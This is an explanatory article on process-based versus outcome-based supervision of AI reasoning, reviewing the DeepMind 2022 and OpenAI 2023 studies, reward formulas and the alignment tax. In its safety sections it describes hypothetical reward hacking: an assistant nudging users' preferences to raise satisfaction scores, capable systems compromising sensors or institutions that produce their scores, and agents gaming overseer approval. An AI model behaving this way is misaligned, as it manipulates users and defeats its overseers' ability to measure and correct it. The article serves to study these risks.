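# Process-based and outcome-based supervision of AI reasoning: the evidence on their relative cost

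## Grading the steps or grading the answer, and what each can cost

Process supervision and outcome supervision are two ways of giving training feedback to an AI model that works through a problem in steps. Outcome supervision bases feedback only on the final result, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. Process supervision gives feedback on every step, including the last one, which states the answer. The distinction applies to any sequence of actions, but most of the experiments concern language models solving mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer and a person can read the steps.

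Some AI safety researchers favour process supervision because it rewards reasoning that an overseer has reviewed and approved. Few developers would adopt it for that reason alone if it made their models much weaker or much more expensive. The evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI reported in 2023 that grading steps gave better results in competition mathematics than grading answers. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek built a strong reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, largely by rewarding correct answers without grading the steps.

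### How a model learns from graded solutions

A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the problem and the text so far, and a sampling program draws one. Reasoning models write intermediate steps before answering, and researchers call this text the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. The model being trained to write solutions is called the policy.

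Reinforcement learning improves the policy by trial and error. The policy writes several solutions to a problem, a grader gives each one a number (the reward), and a small change to the parameters makes the better solutions more probable next time. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the simplest form of that change:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \big(R(x,y) - b(x)\big) \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(w_i \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

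Here $\Delta\theta$ is the change to the parameters $\theta$, and $\propto$ means "is proportional to". The problem is $x$, the solution $y$ consists of the tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$, and $p_\theta$ is the policy's probability for each token given the ones before it. Each term of the sum is the direction to move $\theta$ to make that token more likely. The bracket sets the size and sign of the move, where $R$ is the reward and $b$ is a baseline, a rough estimate of the reward for this problem.

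A common baseline is the average reward over a group of solutions to the same problem. Suppose the policy generates four solutions that earn 1, 0, 0 and 1. Subtracting the average of 0.5 from each reward gives 0.5 for the two correct solutions and −0.5 for the two wrong ones, so the update makes the correct solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method behind DeepSeek-R1, also divides these differences by the standard deviation of the group's rewards (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*). If all four solutions are right, or all four are wrong, the differences are zero and the problem provides no training signal.

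In much of mathematics, a short program can grade an answer by comparing it with a known one. When no such check exists, or when the steps should be graded, developers train a second model, called a reward model, to produce the scores. An outcome reward model (ORM) is trained on solutions labeled by whether their final answers were right, while a process reward model (PRM) is trained on labels for each step.

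Reward models are also useful after training. In best-of-N, the policy writes N solutions to a problem, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The policy doesn't change, so a best-of-N test measures how well the reward model picks among solutions, not how well a policy would learn from its scores. To rank whole solutions, a PRM's step scores must also be combined into one number. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) multiplies the probabilities that each step is correct, while *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) takes the lowest step score. For steps scored 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, multiplying gives about 0.22 and taking the lowest gives 0.3. Multiplying also slightly penalizes long solutions, since each extra step lowers the product.

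### One problem, two solutions

The outcome reward for a solution is

$$R_{\text{out}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the final answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the process reward, for a solution with steps $z_1, \dots, z_K$, adds up a score for every step:

$$R_{\text{proc}}(x,y) = \sum_{t=1}^{K} r_t(x, z_1, \dots, z_t)$$

Each score $r_t$ may depend on the problem and on the steps up to that point. Some designs divide the sum of the scores by $K$, which gives the share of good steps. Others mix the two rewards. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) does this with a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1: $R = \lambda R_{\text{proc}} + (1-\lambda) R_{\text{out}}$.

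A plumber works 3 hours on Monday and 1.5 hours on Tuesday, at 40 euros an hour. Parts cost 25 euros, and the customer has already paid a 50-euro deposit. How much does the customer still owe? The correct answer is 155 euros. Here are two flawed attempts, with scores from a grader who judges each step on its own.

| | Solution A | Solution B |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 hours | 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 hours |
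| Step 2 | 4.5 × 40 = 180 | 4.5 × 40 = 180 |
| Step 3 | 180 + 25 = 205 | 180 + 25 = 205 |
| Step 4 | 205 − 50 = 155 | 205 − 50 = 165 |
| Outcome reward | 1 | 0 |
| Step scores | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| Process reward | 3 | 3 |

Multiplying Monday's hours by Tuesday's makes no sense, but 3 × 1.5 happens to equal 3 + 1.5, so Solution A reaches the right answer. Solution B is correct until a mistake in the last subtraction. The outcome reward gives A full credit and B none, while the process reward gives them the same score. A stricter way of labelling steps ranks B above A. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to find the first major mistake and counted every step from there on as incorrect. Under that rule, A scores 0 and B still scores 3.

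The customer should prefer A because he wants the right bill, but a pupil who copies the method should prefer B. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind therefore separately report the trace error, which is the share of solutions with a correct final answer that contain at least one wrong step. Checking the answer cannot catch these mistakes. Their paper includes a model's solution that they chose for being especially bad. The problem is to find how many face masks Tyrion uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model, which was trained on final answers, wrote "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day" and then reached the correct answer, 12.

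The plumber's bill also shows the problem of credit assignment, which is working out which steps caused a success or a failure. In the update formula above, a single number multiplies every token of the solution. An outcome reward therefore makes A's senseless multiplication more likely along with its good steps, and B's three good steps less likely along with its mistake. Over many samples these errors tend to average out, because good steps appear more often in correct solutions than in incorrect ones. So outcome supervision can work, but it may need many samples. Lightman and colleagues point out that it is weakest on hard problems. Most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so marking another attempt wrong adds little information, whereas a step label shows where the error is.

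Process rewards help with credit assignment only if training uses them step by step. If the trainer adds them up and applies the total to the whole solution, A and B each get a 3 and every token in them gets the same credit. Wang and colleagues instead give a reward at the end of each step. Even then, ordinary reinforcement learning credits a step with its own reward plus all later ones, $r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_K$, so a step can get credit for what it leads to. A purer design, which Uesato and colleagues used in their reinforcement learning with a PRM, treats each step as its own episode and credits it with $r_t$ alone. The difference is mostly technical in arithmetic, but the safety argument depends on it.

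### Why safety researchers wanted to grade the process

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, a non-profit research lab, made the best-known case for process supervision in their April 2022 essay *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes*. They describe a spectrum of systems. At one end, training adjusts a system's parts in whatever way improves the whole system's score. At the other end, systems are built from subtasks that people understand, and each subtask is supervised directly. People already trust a good deal of work because they understand how it is done. Engineers, for example, expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, even though no very similar telescope had a track record.

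Ought thinks most real systems will fall between purely process-based and purely outcome-based supervision. One of the essay's examples is an AI adviser for business decisions. The outcome-based version trains on long-term returns and learns to make whatever choices look good in hindsight. The process-based version imitates choices that look good to a human supervisor in advance, after a thorough evaluation with the help of AI tools. An intermediate version takes several options the supervisor finds about equally good and uses an opaque predictor of returns to choose among them.

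The essay gives a short-term reason for process supervision and a long-term one. In the short term, process supervision would let people use AI on tasks whose outcomes nobody can observe in time for training, such as forecasts over decades, policy decisions and research on AI alignment itself. If outcomes are the only training signal, AI will get better first at tasks with plentiful outcome data, such as holding a viewer's attention or persuading someone in a short conversation. This argument makes a large assumption, that people or machines can break long tasks into short ones that make sense by themselves. Ought calls this the fundamental problem to solve.

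The long-term reason is reward hacking, in which a system scores well through behaviour its designers did not want. An outcome measure is usually a stand-in for what people care about, and it cannot fully separate good results from those that only seem good. Ought expects that sufficiently capable systems trained on such measures will eventually find it easier to compromise the sensors or corrupt the institutions that produce the score than to produce good results. In a milder example from Uesato and colleagues, an assistant trained to maximise its users' total satisfaction could gain by nudging them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rated each action as it happened, training could credit the action with that rating alone. The assistant might still change users' preferences, but the action that caused the change would earn no extra reward for it, so training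 would not select for such changes.

Ought credits this mainly to Paul Christiano and Jon Uesato. In 2014 Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which estimate how highly an overseer would rate each available action after thinking about it at length, then take the action with the highest estimate. A goal-directed agent instead looks for the action with the best consequences by some fixed criterion. Christiano expected approval-directed agents to fail less severely. An overseer who rated actions carelessly would produce a half-hearted agent, whereas a slightly wrong goal would give a capable agent a reason to hide the mistake. Below, *overseer approval* means a judgement of how good a step looks, made without seeing what the step leads to.

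This approach inherently limits an agent to its overseer's judgment. An agent that plays chess for its overseer's approval makes the moves that the overseer thinks are good, though a better player might find better ones. Christiano proposed starting with simple agents and overseers and strengthening both together, which leaves open how many resources this takes and whether the overseers keep pace with the agents. An agent can also game approval, because if it searches widely enough, it will find actions that the overseer mistakenly rates highly.

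Ought acknowledged that commercial pressure works against process-based systems. A developer with a system of meaningful parts and one overall metric can almost always raise the metric by training the whole system end to end, but the parts then no longer make sense separately. The essay suggests that an advanced process-based system might resist this by rejecting changes that blur the roles of its parts. One reader on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, replied that the people maintaining such a system would have little reason to build in that rule. The reader thought modular systems could win on price instead, because many products can share the cost of training one general component.

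The essay's conclusion also depends on whether process supervision can compete. The essay predicts that if early advanced systems cause trouble, people will switch to process supervision for the most important uses, provided it works well enough by then to be a realistic option.

### Where the step scores come from

Judging whether a step is good is harder than checking a final answer, such as 155, against an answer key. The methods in use for grading steps fall into three groups: judgement, comparison with a reference solution, and rollouts.

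When steps are graded by judgement, a person or a model reads each step and decides whether it is good. Lightman and colleagues' labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were subtly misleading, or valid but a poor idea. A competent judge would reject the first step of Solution A. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes human labels as the most faithful kind, but expensive and limited in scale. A model can judge far more steps, but it will miss any kinds of error it cannot recognise.

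Grading steps by comparison requires a worked solution to each problem. Palandye and colleagues give a step 1 point if its calculation matches the expected one to within a tiny numerical tolerance, and 0 otherwise. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares text and sets the reward for a step at $2M/T$, where $M$ is the number of elements in the stretches that match between the model's step and the expert's, and $T$ is the combined length of the two steps. Such scores take little work to compute once the reference solution exists, but a valid solution that uses a different method may score badly. Comparing only numerical results would also give Solution A full marks, since 4.5 is the expected figure.

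A rollout is a sampled continuation from some point in a solution to its end. Wang and colleagues define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and they estimate it by having a model complete the solution $N$ times from that step. If the completions end in answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$ and the correct answer is $a^*$, the soft score is the fraction that succeed:

$$r_t = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{a_j = a^*\}$$

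The hard score is 1 if at least one completion succeeds and 0 if none does. If seven of eight completions from the senseless step "3 × 1.5 = 4.5 hours" reach 155, the step scores 0.875 on the soft rule and 1 on the hard one. Yang and colleagues cite studies in which automatically generated step labels are worse than the judgements of people or language models, although filtering for agreement makes them more reliable.

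Rollouts score every step, and in that sense they are process supervision. But the scores come from final answers, so they have the weakness that worried Ought: a bad step that helps produce a highly rated result will also score highly. Uesato and colleagues note the same ambiguity with human graders, who can evaluate a step directly or judge it by how it turned out. If rollout-based scores do well in an experiment, that is therefore good evidence that dense feedback helps training, but much weaker evidence that overseer approval would do as well.

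### The alignment tax, in four parts

LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* defines the tax as the extra cost of ensuring that an AI system is aligned, compared with building an unaligned one. This cost may be money, developer time, computing power or lost performance. In the best case there is no tax, and so no reason to deploy the unaligned system. The tax can be negative if the safer method also works better, which OpenAI claimed was true of process supervision in mathematics.

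In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, separates three kinds of alignment tax: lost performance, development costs, and delay before release. He suggests measuring lost performance by how much extra computation the aligned model needs at the time of use to match an unaligned one. If it must always write two solutions and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. Leike argues that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, but that using ten times the computation could be acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research and don't compete in a market.

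A comparison of grading steps and grading answers is more useful if it considers labels, compute, accuracy of final results, and engineering effort separately, because methods often improve one by making another worse.

Outcome supervision takes less labelling wherever answers are easy to check. Uesato and colleagues report that a final-answer label takes 1 to 4 tokens per question, compared with hundreds for a written-out solution. An answer key can also be reused to grade any policy's solutions to the same question. A person's verdict on a step applies only to that step in that solution, so once the policy starts writing differently, the developer must buy new labels or trust a reward model to generalise from the old ones.

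Rollouts replace much of the human labelling with compute. Wang and colleagues used eight rollouts per step, so labelling the three steps before the final answer in the plumber's problem would take 24 further rollouts, whereas an outcome check needs none. A trained PRM avoids repeating that work but adds a second model that must run on every solution.

Accuracy here means the share of problems with a correct final answer, and the tax may be negative on this measure. Accuracy doesn't include trace error, however, and two methods with the same accuracy may differ a good deal in how often their reasoning is sound. Comparing them on accuracy alone can therefore understate the benefit of process supervision.

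Engineering effort is the hardest of the four to quantify. Grading steps requires someone to divide free text into steps, decide what counts as a mistake, and keep the policy from exploiting the scores. Lightman and colleagues trained their model to write each step on its own line to make the text easier to divide, and Palandye and colleagues discouraged padding by penalizing solutions more than one and a half times as long as the reference. A program that compares final answers avoids most of this work, but it needs problems with checkable answers, which rules out forecasts over decades and policy decisions.

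## DeepMind's 2022 test on grade-school mathematics

Uesato and colleagues ran the first comprehensive comparison of process and outcome supervision on a task in ordinary language. They separately measured how often the model's answer was wrong (final-answer error) and how often a correct answer involved faulty steps (trace error). Models trained on answers alone reached the right answer about as often as models trained on worked solutions, but had higher trace error.

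### Problems, model and training methods

The problems came from GSM8K, a dataset of 8,500 word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). In one problem, Carl buys ten packs of six cookies at 10 cents a cookie, and the solver must work out his change from a $10 bill. The problems take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and each comes with a full, human-written solution. DeepMind used 7,118 problems for training, 256 for validation and 1,319 for testing. Every answer is an integer, so a program can grade it by matching text.

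All the models started from the same language model with 70 billion parameters. For the process-based approach, DeepMind used supervised finetuning, which trained the model to reproduce the human-written solutions word for word. This counts as process supervision because the model learns from every step a person wrote. For the outcome-based approach, the only human-written steps DeepMind gave the model were in five worked examples in its prompt.

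DeepMind then improved some of these models by expert iteration, a simple form of reinforcement learning. In each round the policy writes 96 solutions per problem, a filter keeps some of them, and the policy trains to imitate the ones that remain. The study compared three filters:

- The final-answer filter keeps solutions that reach the correct answer.
- The ORM filter keeps the solution with the highest ORM score.
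- The PRM filter works one step at a time. It samples 96 candidates for the next step, keeps the one with the highest PRM score and continues from there.

At test time, each model again wrote 96 solutions. Without a reward model, the system took the most common answer and picked a random solution that reached it. With a reward model, the system used a procedure called reranking. It added up the scores of the solutions that reached each answer, took the answer with the largest total, and picked the highest-scoring solution for that answer.

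### How people labelled the steps

Annotators saw the problem, the reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first major mistake. A step counted as a major mistake if it stated something incorrect or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the right solution. Only 21 of 91 candidates passed the qualifying test, and DeepMind later discarded the training labels from four who disagreed too often with the others. That left 9,856 step labels, covering 1,560 solutions to 530 problems. To make the most of a small budget, DeepMind collected labels only for problems where the finetuned model's most common answer was wrong.

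Measuring trace error took a separate round of labelling, with 200 correct-answer solutions from each of ten models. This was harder than finding the first mistake in a solution with a wrong answer. Those solutions often contain one clear mistake, and on the training data raters agreed on the first wrong step 92% of the time. On correct-answer solutions, they agreed 87% of the time about whether the whole trace was sound. Most of these traces are sound, so two raters guessing at the same rates would agree about 80% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34.

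The study therefore gives each trace error as an average with a range. The low end is the share of solutions in which both raters found a mistake, and the high end is the share in which at least one did.

### Similar answers, different reasoning

| Training | Selection at test time | Final-answer error | Trace error (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples, then final-answer filter | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
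| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Five examples, then final-answer filter | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
| Five examples, then ORM filter | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
| Human solutions, then ORM filter | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
| Human solutions, then PRM filter | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

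The final-answer errors in the first two rows differ by 1.2 percentage points. With 1,319 test problems, each figure has a standard error of about one point, so the two results are nearly tied. With ORM reranking, the gap is 1.8 points, which is still small.

Trace error differs by about eight points in both comparisons. The ranges overlap, but the outcome-trained model does worse at both ends, so counting errors more or less strictly changes the size of the gap but not the ranking. If both raters must agree that a solution is faulty, trace error among the reranked models is 2.1% for the outcome-trained one and 0.6% for the other, or roughly four faulty solutions in 200 against one.

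Most of this difference seems to come from the human-written solutions, and little from the step labels. When DeepMind applied the final-answer filter to a model that had already learned from human solutions, trace error changed little, from 11.4% to 12.1%, and ORM reranking lowered it to 3.7%. For the finetuned model, reranking with the PRM instead of the ORM lowered trace error from 4.4% to 3.5%, a difference well within the disagreement between raters. The study is therefore good evidence that training a model to imitate sound reasoning produces sound reasoning, but weaker evidence about what grading the steps adds.

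The last two rows are the most relevant to the alignment tax, because the PRM filter chooses each step by its own score. With 96 samples and reranking, final-answer error was 12.9% for the PRM filter and 12.7% for the ORM filter, so the tax was close to zero. When the model wrote a single solution, taking the most probable token each time, the tax was larger, with errors of 34.4% and 31.2%, though some of that gap could be noise.

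Low trace error also helped when a system could decline to answer the problems its reward model scored lowest. By declining 30% of problems, the finetuned model with PRM reranking cut its final-answer error from 14.1% to 2.7%, about fivefold. The model trained on final answers cut its error only threefold. Uesato and colleagues suggest that a reward model's confidence is more reliable when sound steps and correct answers go together, though they did not test this. On harder pre-algebra problems from another dataset, all the models had error rates between 60% and 70%, with no clear advantage for either kind of supervision.

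### Right answers from wrong steps

In the face-mask solution, only the words are wrong. The model correctly works out that Tyrion uses six masks a day, but its reason for then doubling the number is that "there are 2 days in a day". Both calculations are correct and in a sensible order, so even a program that checked the arithmetic of every step would pass this solution, and the error can be found only by reading the sentences.

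The study also includes five randomly chosen traces from the same model that were marked as faulty. In one, a boat takes on two litres of water for every ten feet rowed, and the shore is 80 feet away. The model misplaces the decimal point and concludes that the boat took on 1.6 litres, but then gives the correct final answer, 16. Another of the five probably wasn't faulty. A rater marked it down for a blank line before the answer, but the researchers would have called it correct.

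*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) classifies such cases in a newer model trained on outcomes. Some errors don't affect the answer, as when a model finds −5 instead of 5 but the question asks for the absolute value. Others lead to the right answer by numerical coincidence, like the plumber's 3 × 1.5. In a "miracle step", the right expression appears after reasoning that doesn't lead to it, like the 16 in the boat problem.

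A correct answer is weaker evidence of correct reasoning when problems are harder than those in GSM8K. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts with doctoral-level mathematics check solutions from twelve open models, and kept only the solutions on which three experts agreed. Among solutions with correct answers, the share containing a wrong step was 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH (a dataset of competition problems), and 32.2% and 51.8% on two sets of olympiad-level problems.

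More training on final answers does not necessarily fix this. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on final answers. Accuracy rose steadily, but the trace error stayed at around 30%. A language model judged the solutions, so the exact level is uncertain. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports a similar trace error of 26% for a model from the same family, with Claude as the judge.

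### How an outcome reward model came to judge steps

DeepMind's most surprising result was that the ORM's predictions matched human step labels more often than outcome labels, the kind it was trained on. On the PRM's validation set of 162 solutions, they matched the step labels on 85% of steps and the outcome labels on 77%. The ORM predicts after each step whether the solution will end in the correct answer, so every step of a solution has the same outcome label. In the plumber's Solution B, which goes wrong only in the last subtraction, all four outcome labels are "incorrect", while the first three step labels are "correct" and the last is "incorrect".

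Part of this follows from the set-up. The first three steps of Solution B contain no mistakes, so a sensible prediction at that point is "correct", which matches the step labels but not the outcome labels. But the same pattern appears at the last step alone, where that explanation doesn't apply. There the two kinds of label differ only for solutions that reach the right answer through a mistake, like the plumber's Solution A. The ORM must have given low scores to some of these solutions even though their outcome labels were "correct".

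Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step is easier to learn than working out the answer internally and comparing it with the solution's answer. In grade-school mathematics, bad steps usually lead to wrong answers, so a model that detects bad steps will predict outcomes well. The reranking results support this. Trace error is measured only on solutions with correct answers, and a reward model that scored only the answer would have no basis for choosing among them. Yet ORM reranking cut the finetuned model's trace error from 11.4% to 4.4%.

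Training against the ORM also reduced errors. When training started from the five-example prompt, trace error after reranking was 12.4% with the final-answer filter and 5.5% with the ORM filter. Final-answer error fell from 16.6% to 13.8%. The final-answer filter accepts the face-mask solution, whereas an ORM that penalises senseless steps will tend to rank it below a sound one. This can give the ORM filter an advantage even though its score only estimates whether the answer is right, which the final-answer filter checks directly. Some of the gain may also come from strictness, since the final-answer filter kept every solution with a correct answer and the ORM filter kept only the best of 96.

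Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) took the idea further in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a language model to write a critique of a solution, label each step, and then give a verdict on the whole. The reward depended only on whether the verdict was right. Training on 3,200 solutions labelled by outcome raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on ProcessBench from 60.3 to 85.2. The score combines accuracy at locating the first mistake with accuracy at recognising error-free solutions. A 72-billion-parameter PRM, trained on labels from rollouts and a stronger model, scored 78.3.

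The written critique seems to matter a great deal. Two methods that learn step scores from the same 3,200 outcome labels, but without a critique, scored only 26.7 and 28.6. They did worst on the olympiad problems, so an ordinary ORM may imitate step labels well on GSM8K but poorly on harder problems. Training a model to solve problems can also make it good at judging steps. In *Is PRM Necessary?*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) prompted DeepSeek-R1 to judge steps, and it scored 83.5 without any training on step labels.

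### Which method used less data

Uesato and colleagues concluded that outcome supervision reached a similar final-answer error with less labelling. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI later described the same study as showing that process supervision reached a similar error "with less data". Both descriptions are defensible, because Uesato and colleagues trained both policies and reward models, and the comparison differs between the two.

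Outcome supervision required far less labeling to train the policy. Answers of up to four tokens each add up to fewer than 30,000 tokens of labels for the whole training set. Written-out solutions would total about 1.4 million tokens if they averaged 200 tokens each.

DeepMind trained the ORM on 96 sampled solutions per problem, or about 680,000 if it used the whole training set. The PRM was trained on 1,560 newly labelled solutions and did slightly better at reranking. This is probably what OpenAI had in mind. However, the comparison understates the data behind the PRM, because DeepMind started its training from the finished ORM, so the PRM also benefited from the ORM's data. The PRM's labels also required more human work per solution. Once the policy has written the 680,000 solutions, a program can label them from an answer key, while qualified people had to read every line of the 1,560.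 OpenAI attributes its more favourable result for process supervision to having collected many more step labels.

### Why mathematics is a favourable case

Uesato and colleagues warn against applying their results to other fields. In mathematics, a wrong step usually makes the answer wrong, so rewarding right answers also tends to reward right steps. In other fields, bad behaviour may improve the measured result, as when an assistant scores better by manipulating its users' preferences.

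A theorem by Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, makes the condition explicit. Let $p$ be the share of solutions with sound reasoning, $\alpha$ the probability that sound reasoning reaches the correct answer, and $\beta$ the probability that faulty reasoning does. Under GRPO with large groups, and with $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of the rewards, the average credit is

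$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \qquad\qquad \text{faulty: } \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

Suppose half the solutions are sound, and that sound reasoning succeeds 90% of the time and faulty reasoning 30%. The average reward is 0.6. Before dividing by $\sigma$, sound solutions therefore score 0.3 above average and faulty ones 0.3 below, so training on answers alone makes sound reasoning more common. In the manipulation example, $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, so both signs flip and the same training makes the bad process more common.

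Even in mathematics, the theorem is weaker than it might seem. It concerns the average over all faulty solutions, and a faulty solution that happens to reach the right answer still earns the full reward. The theorem can therefore be consistent with the constant trace error that Ding and colleagues found. If accuracy rises from 40% to 80% while trace error stays at 30%, the share of all attempts that are sound throughout doubles from 28% to 56%, but the share that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning also doubles, from 12% to 24%.

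Fan and colleagues predict from their analysis that training a judge on outcomes will teach it less about steps when the steps only loosely determine success. They tried the method outside mathematics, on AI agents that search the web and use software tools. These agents can often recover from a bad step. Across three models, accuracy at finding the first mistake rose by 2.5 to 5.4 points. The two of these models with 4 billion parameters had gained 14 and 25 points on ProcessBench, although that benchmark scores answers differently.

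## OpenAI's 2023 test on competition mathematics and its claim of a negative alignment tax

DeepMind's two kinds of supervision performed almost equally well on final answers, but its problems were easy and it had fewer than 10,000 step labels. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI compared reward models again, using a stronger model, harder problems and about 80 times as many step labels. The process reward model clearly outperformed the outcome reward model. They kept the policy, which they call the generator, fixed throughout and tested each reward model by best-of-N selection.

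### Collecting 800,000 step labels

OpenAI built the generator from the base version of GPT-4, which had been trained only to predict the next token. It first finetuned the model on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text, then briefly on model-written solutions with correct final answers to teach it to write one step per line.

The problems came from MATH, a dataset of competition problems. OpenAI moved 4,500 of the dataset's 5,000 test problems into the training set to reduce overfitting, and kept the other 500 for testing. Human labellers then rated the steps in the generator's solutions. OpenAI released all of the resulting dataset, PRM800K, which holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, or nearly 11 labels per solution.

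In one solution in the dataset, the model tries to find the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. In the third step, it rewrites 200,000 as 2⁵ × 10⁴, which equals 320,000. The labeller marked that step as wrong, rated four alternative versions of it, and left the rest of the solution unlabelled. The model's final answer was 320,000, which cannot be a factor of 200,000 because it is larger.

Lightman and colleagues supervised each solution only up to the first error, partly to keep the comparison simple. When a solution is correct, process and outcome supervision both indicate that every step is right. When it is wrong, both indicate that there is a mistake, but only process supervision shows where. In a ten-step solution, the first mistake can be in ten places or nowhere, so the step labels carry at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits, compared with 1 bit for labeling the whole solution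 right or wrong.

The rule also keeps the human effort similar for process and outcome supervision. Without an answer key, a person can judge a solution only by looking for its first mistake, and that search produces the step labels anyway. But MATH has an answer key, so outcome labels in this study required no human work.

When choosing solutions to label, OpenAI favoured "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current PRM. The PRM's scores must be wrong for at least one step in each of these. OpenAI retrained the PRM several times as it collected labels, and used the newest version to choose the next batch. Selecting solutions this way made the labels more informative, but it also meant that process supervision relied on the answer key to identify wrong answers. A developer working on policy advice or long-range forecasts would need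 some other way to find the PRM's mistakes.

### Picking one solution out of 1,860

The PRM's score for a solution with $K$ steps is the product of the probabilities $p_t$ that each step is correct:

$$S(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{K} p_t$$

Suppose a PRM gives the four steps of a correct solution to the plumber's problem probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.96. The solution's score is their product, 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.96 ≈ 0.87. Solution B has the same first three steps but gets the last subtraction wrong. If the PRM gives that step 0.05, the score falls to about 0.045, so one bad step is enough to give a solution a low score. A correct solution with twelve steps, each scored 0.98, would get 0.98¹² ≈ 0.78 and rank below the four-step one, even though its average step probability is slightly higher.

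The ORM's score for a solution is its prediction at the end of that solution. The generator produced 1,860 solutions to each of the 500 test problems, each reward model selected one per problem, and a program checked the chosen solution's answer. The comparison also includes majority voting, which needs no reward model.

Lightman and colleagues also tested the reward models on questions from recent exams, which the models were less likely to have seen in training. The questions came from the American AP exams in calculus, chemistry and physics and from two mathematics competitions, AMC10 and AMC12. For each question, the reward models chose among 100 solutions.

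| Test | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, held-out problems | 500 | 78.2% | 72.4% | 69.6% |
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC10 and AMC12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All exam questions | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

On MATH, the PRM solved 29 more problems than the ORM. Each solve rate has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the advantage is probably real but its exact size is uncertain. The PRM was ahead at every N, and its lead grew as N increased. A larger pool contains more correct solutions but also more wrong ones that a reward model scores highly, and the ORM was probably more prone to this error.

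The PRM came first in all four groups of exam questions, which suggests that its advantage doesn't depend on having seen similar problems. The ORM did worse than a plain majority vote on all three AP exams, but each had 45 to 60 questions, so a single question changes a score by about two percentage points.

### Comparing the two on the same solutions

The large PRM was trained on 75,000 solutions, most of them chosen because they were misleading, while the large ORM was trained on 100 random solutions per problem, or about 1.2 million in all. Training the ORM on PRM800K alone would have put it at a disadvantage, because so many of those solutions are wrong. Lightman and colleagues also tried adding random solutions to PRM800K, but the ORM did no better. Each reward model was therefore the best they could build with its kind of supervision, but the gap between them could come from the choice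 of solutions as well as from the labels.

The ORM's training labels also included false positives, which are solutions marked correct despite faulty reasoning. The large-scale test can't show how much of the ORM's disadvantage came from these.

Running enough variants with human labellers to separate these effects would have been very expensive. OpenAI instead used the large PRM as a labeller for small models, whose pretraining had taken about 200 times less compute. A small generator wrote between 1 and 200 solutions per problem, and the researchers trained three kinds of small reward model on exactly the same solutions:

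- a PRM trained on the large PRM's step labels
- an ORM trained on the large PRM's verdict on each whole solution
- an ORM trained on whether the final answer matched the answer key

When each reward model was used to choose among 500 solutions, the small PRM did best at every training-set size. This is stronger evidence for process supervision than the large-scale result, because only the labels differed. The ORM trained on the large PRM's judgments also clearly beat the one trained on the answer key. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to the large PRM's better labels for solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. So some of the PRM's lead over ordinary outcome supervision comes from avoiding these false positives, and the rest comes from labels that show where the mistake is.

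They consider the large PRM's labels the fairer baseline, since false positives may be unusually common in MATH, but they leave the choice to the reader. For a developer, the answer key is the more practical baseline because it costs nothing. The PRM's lead is larger with that baseline.

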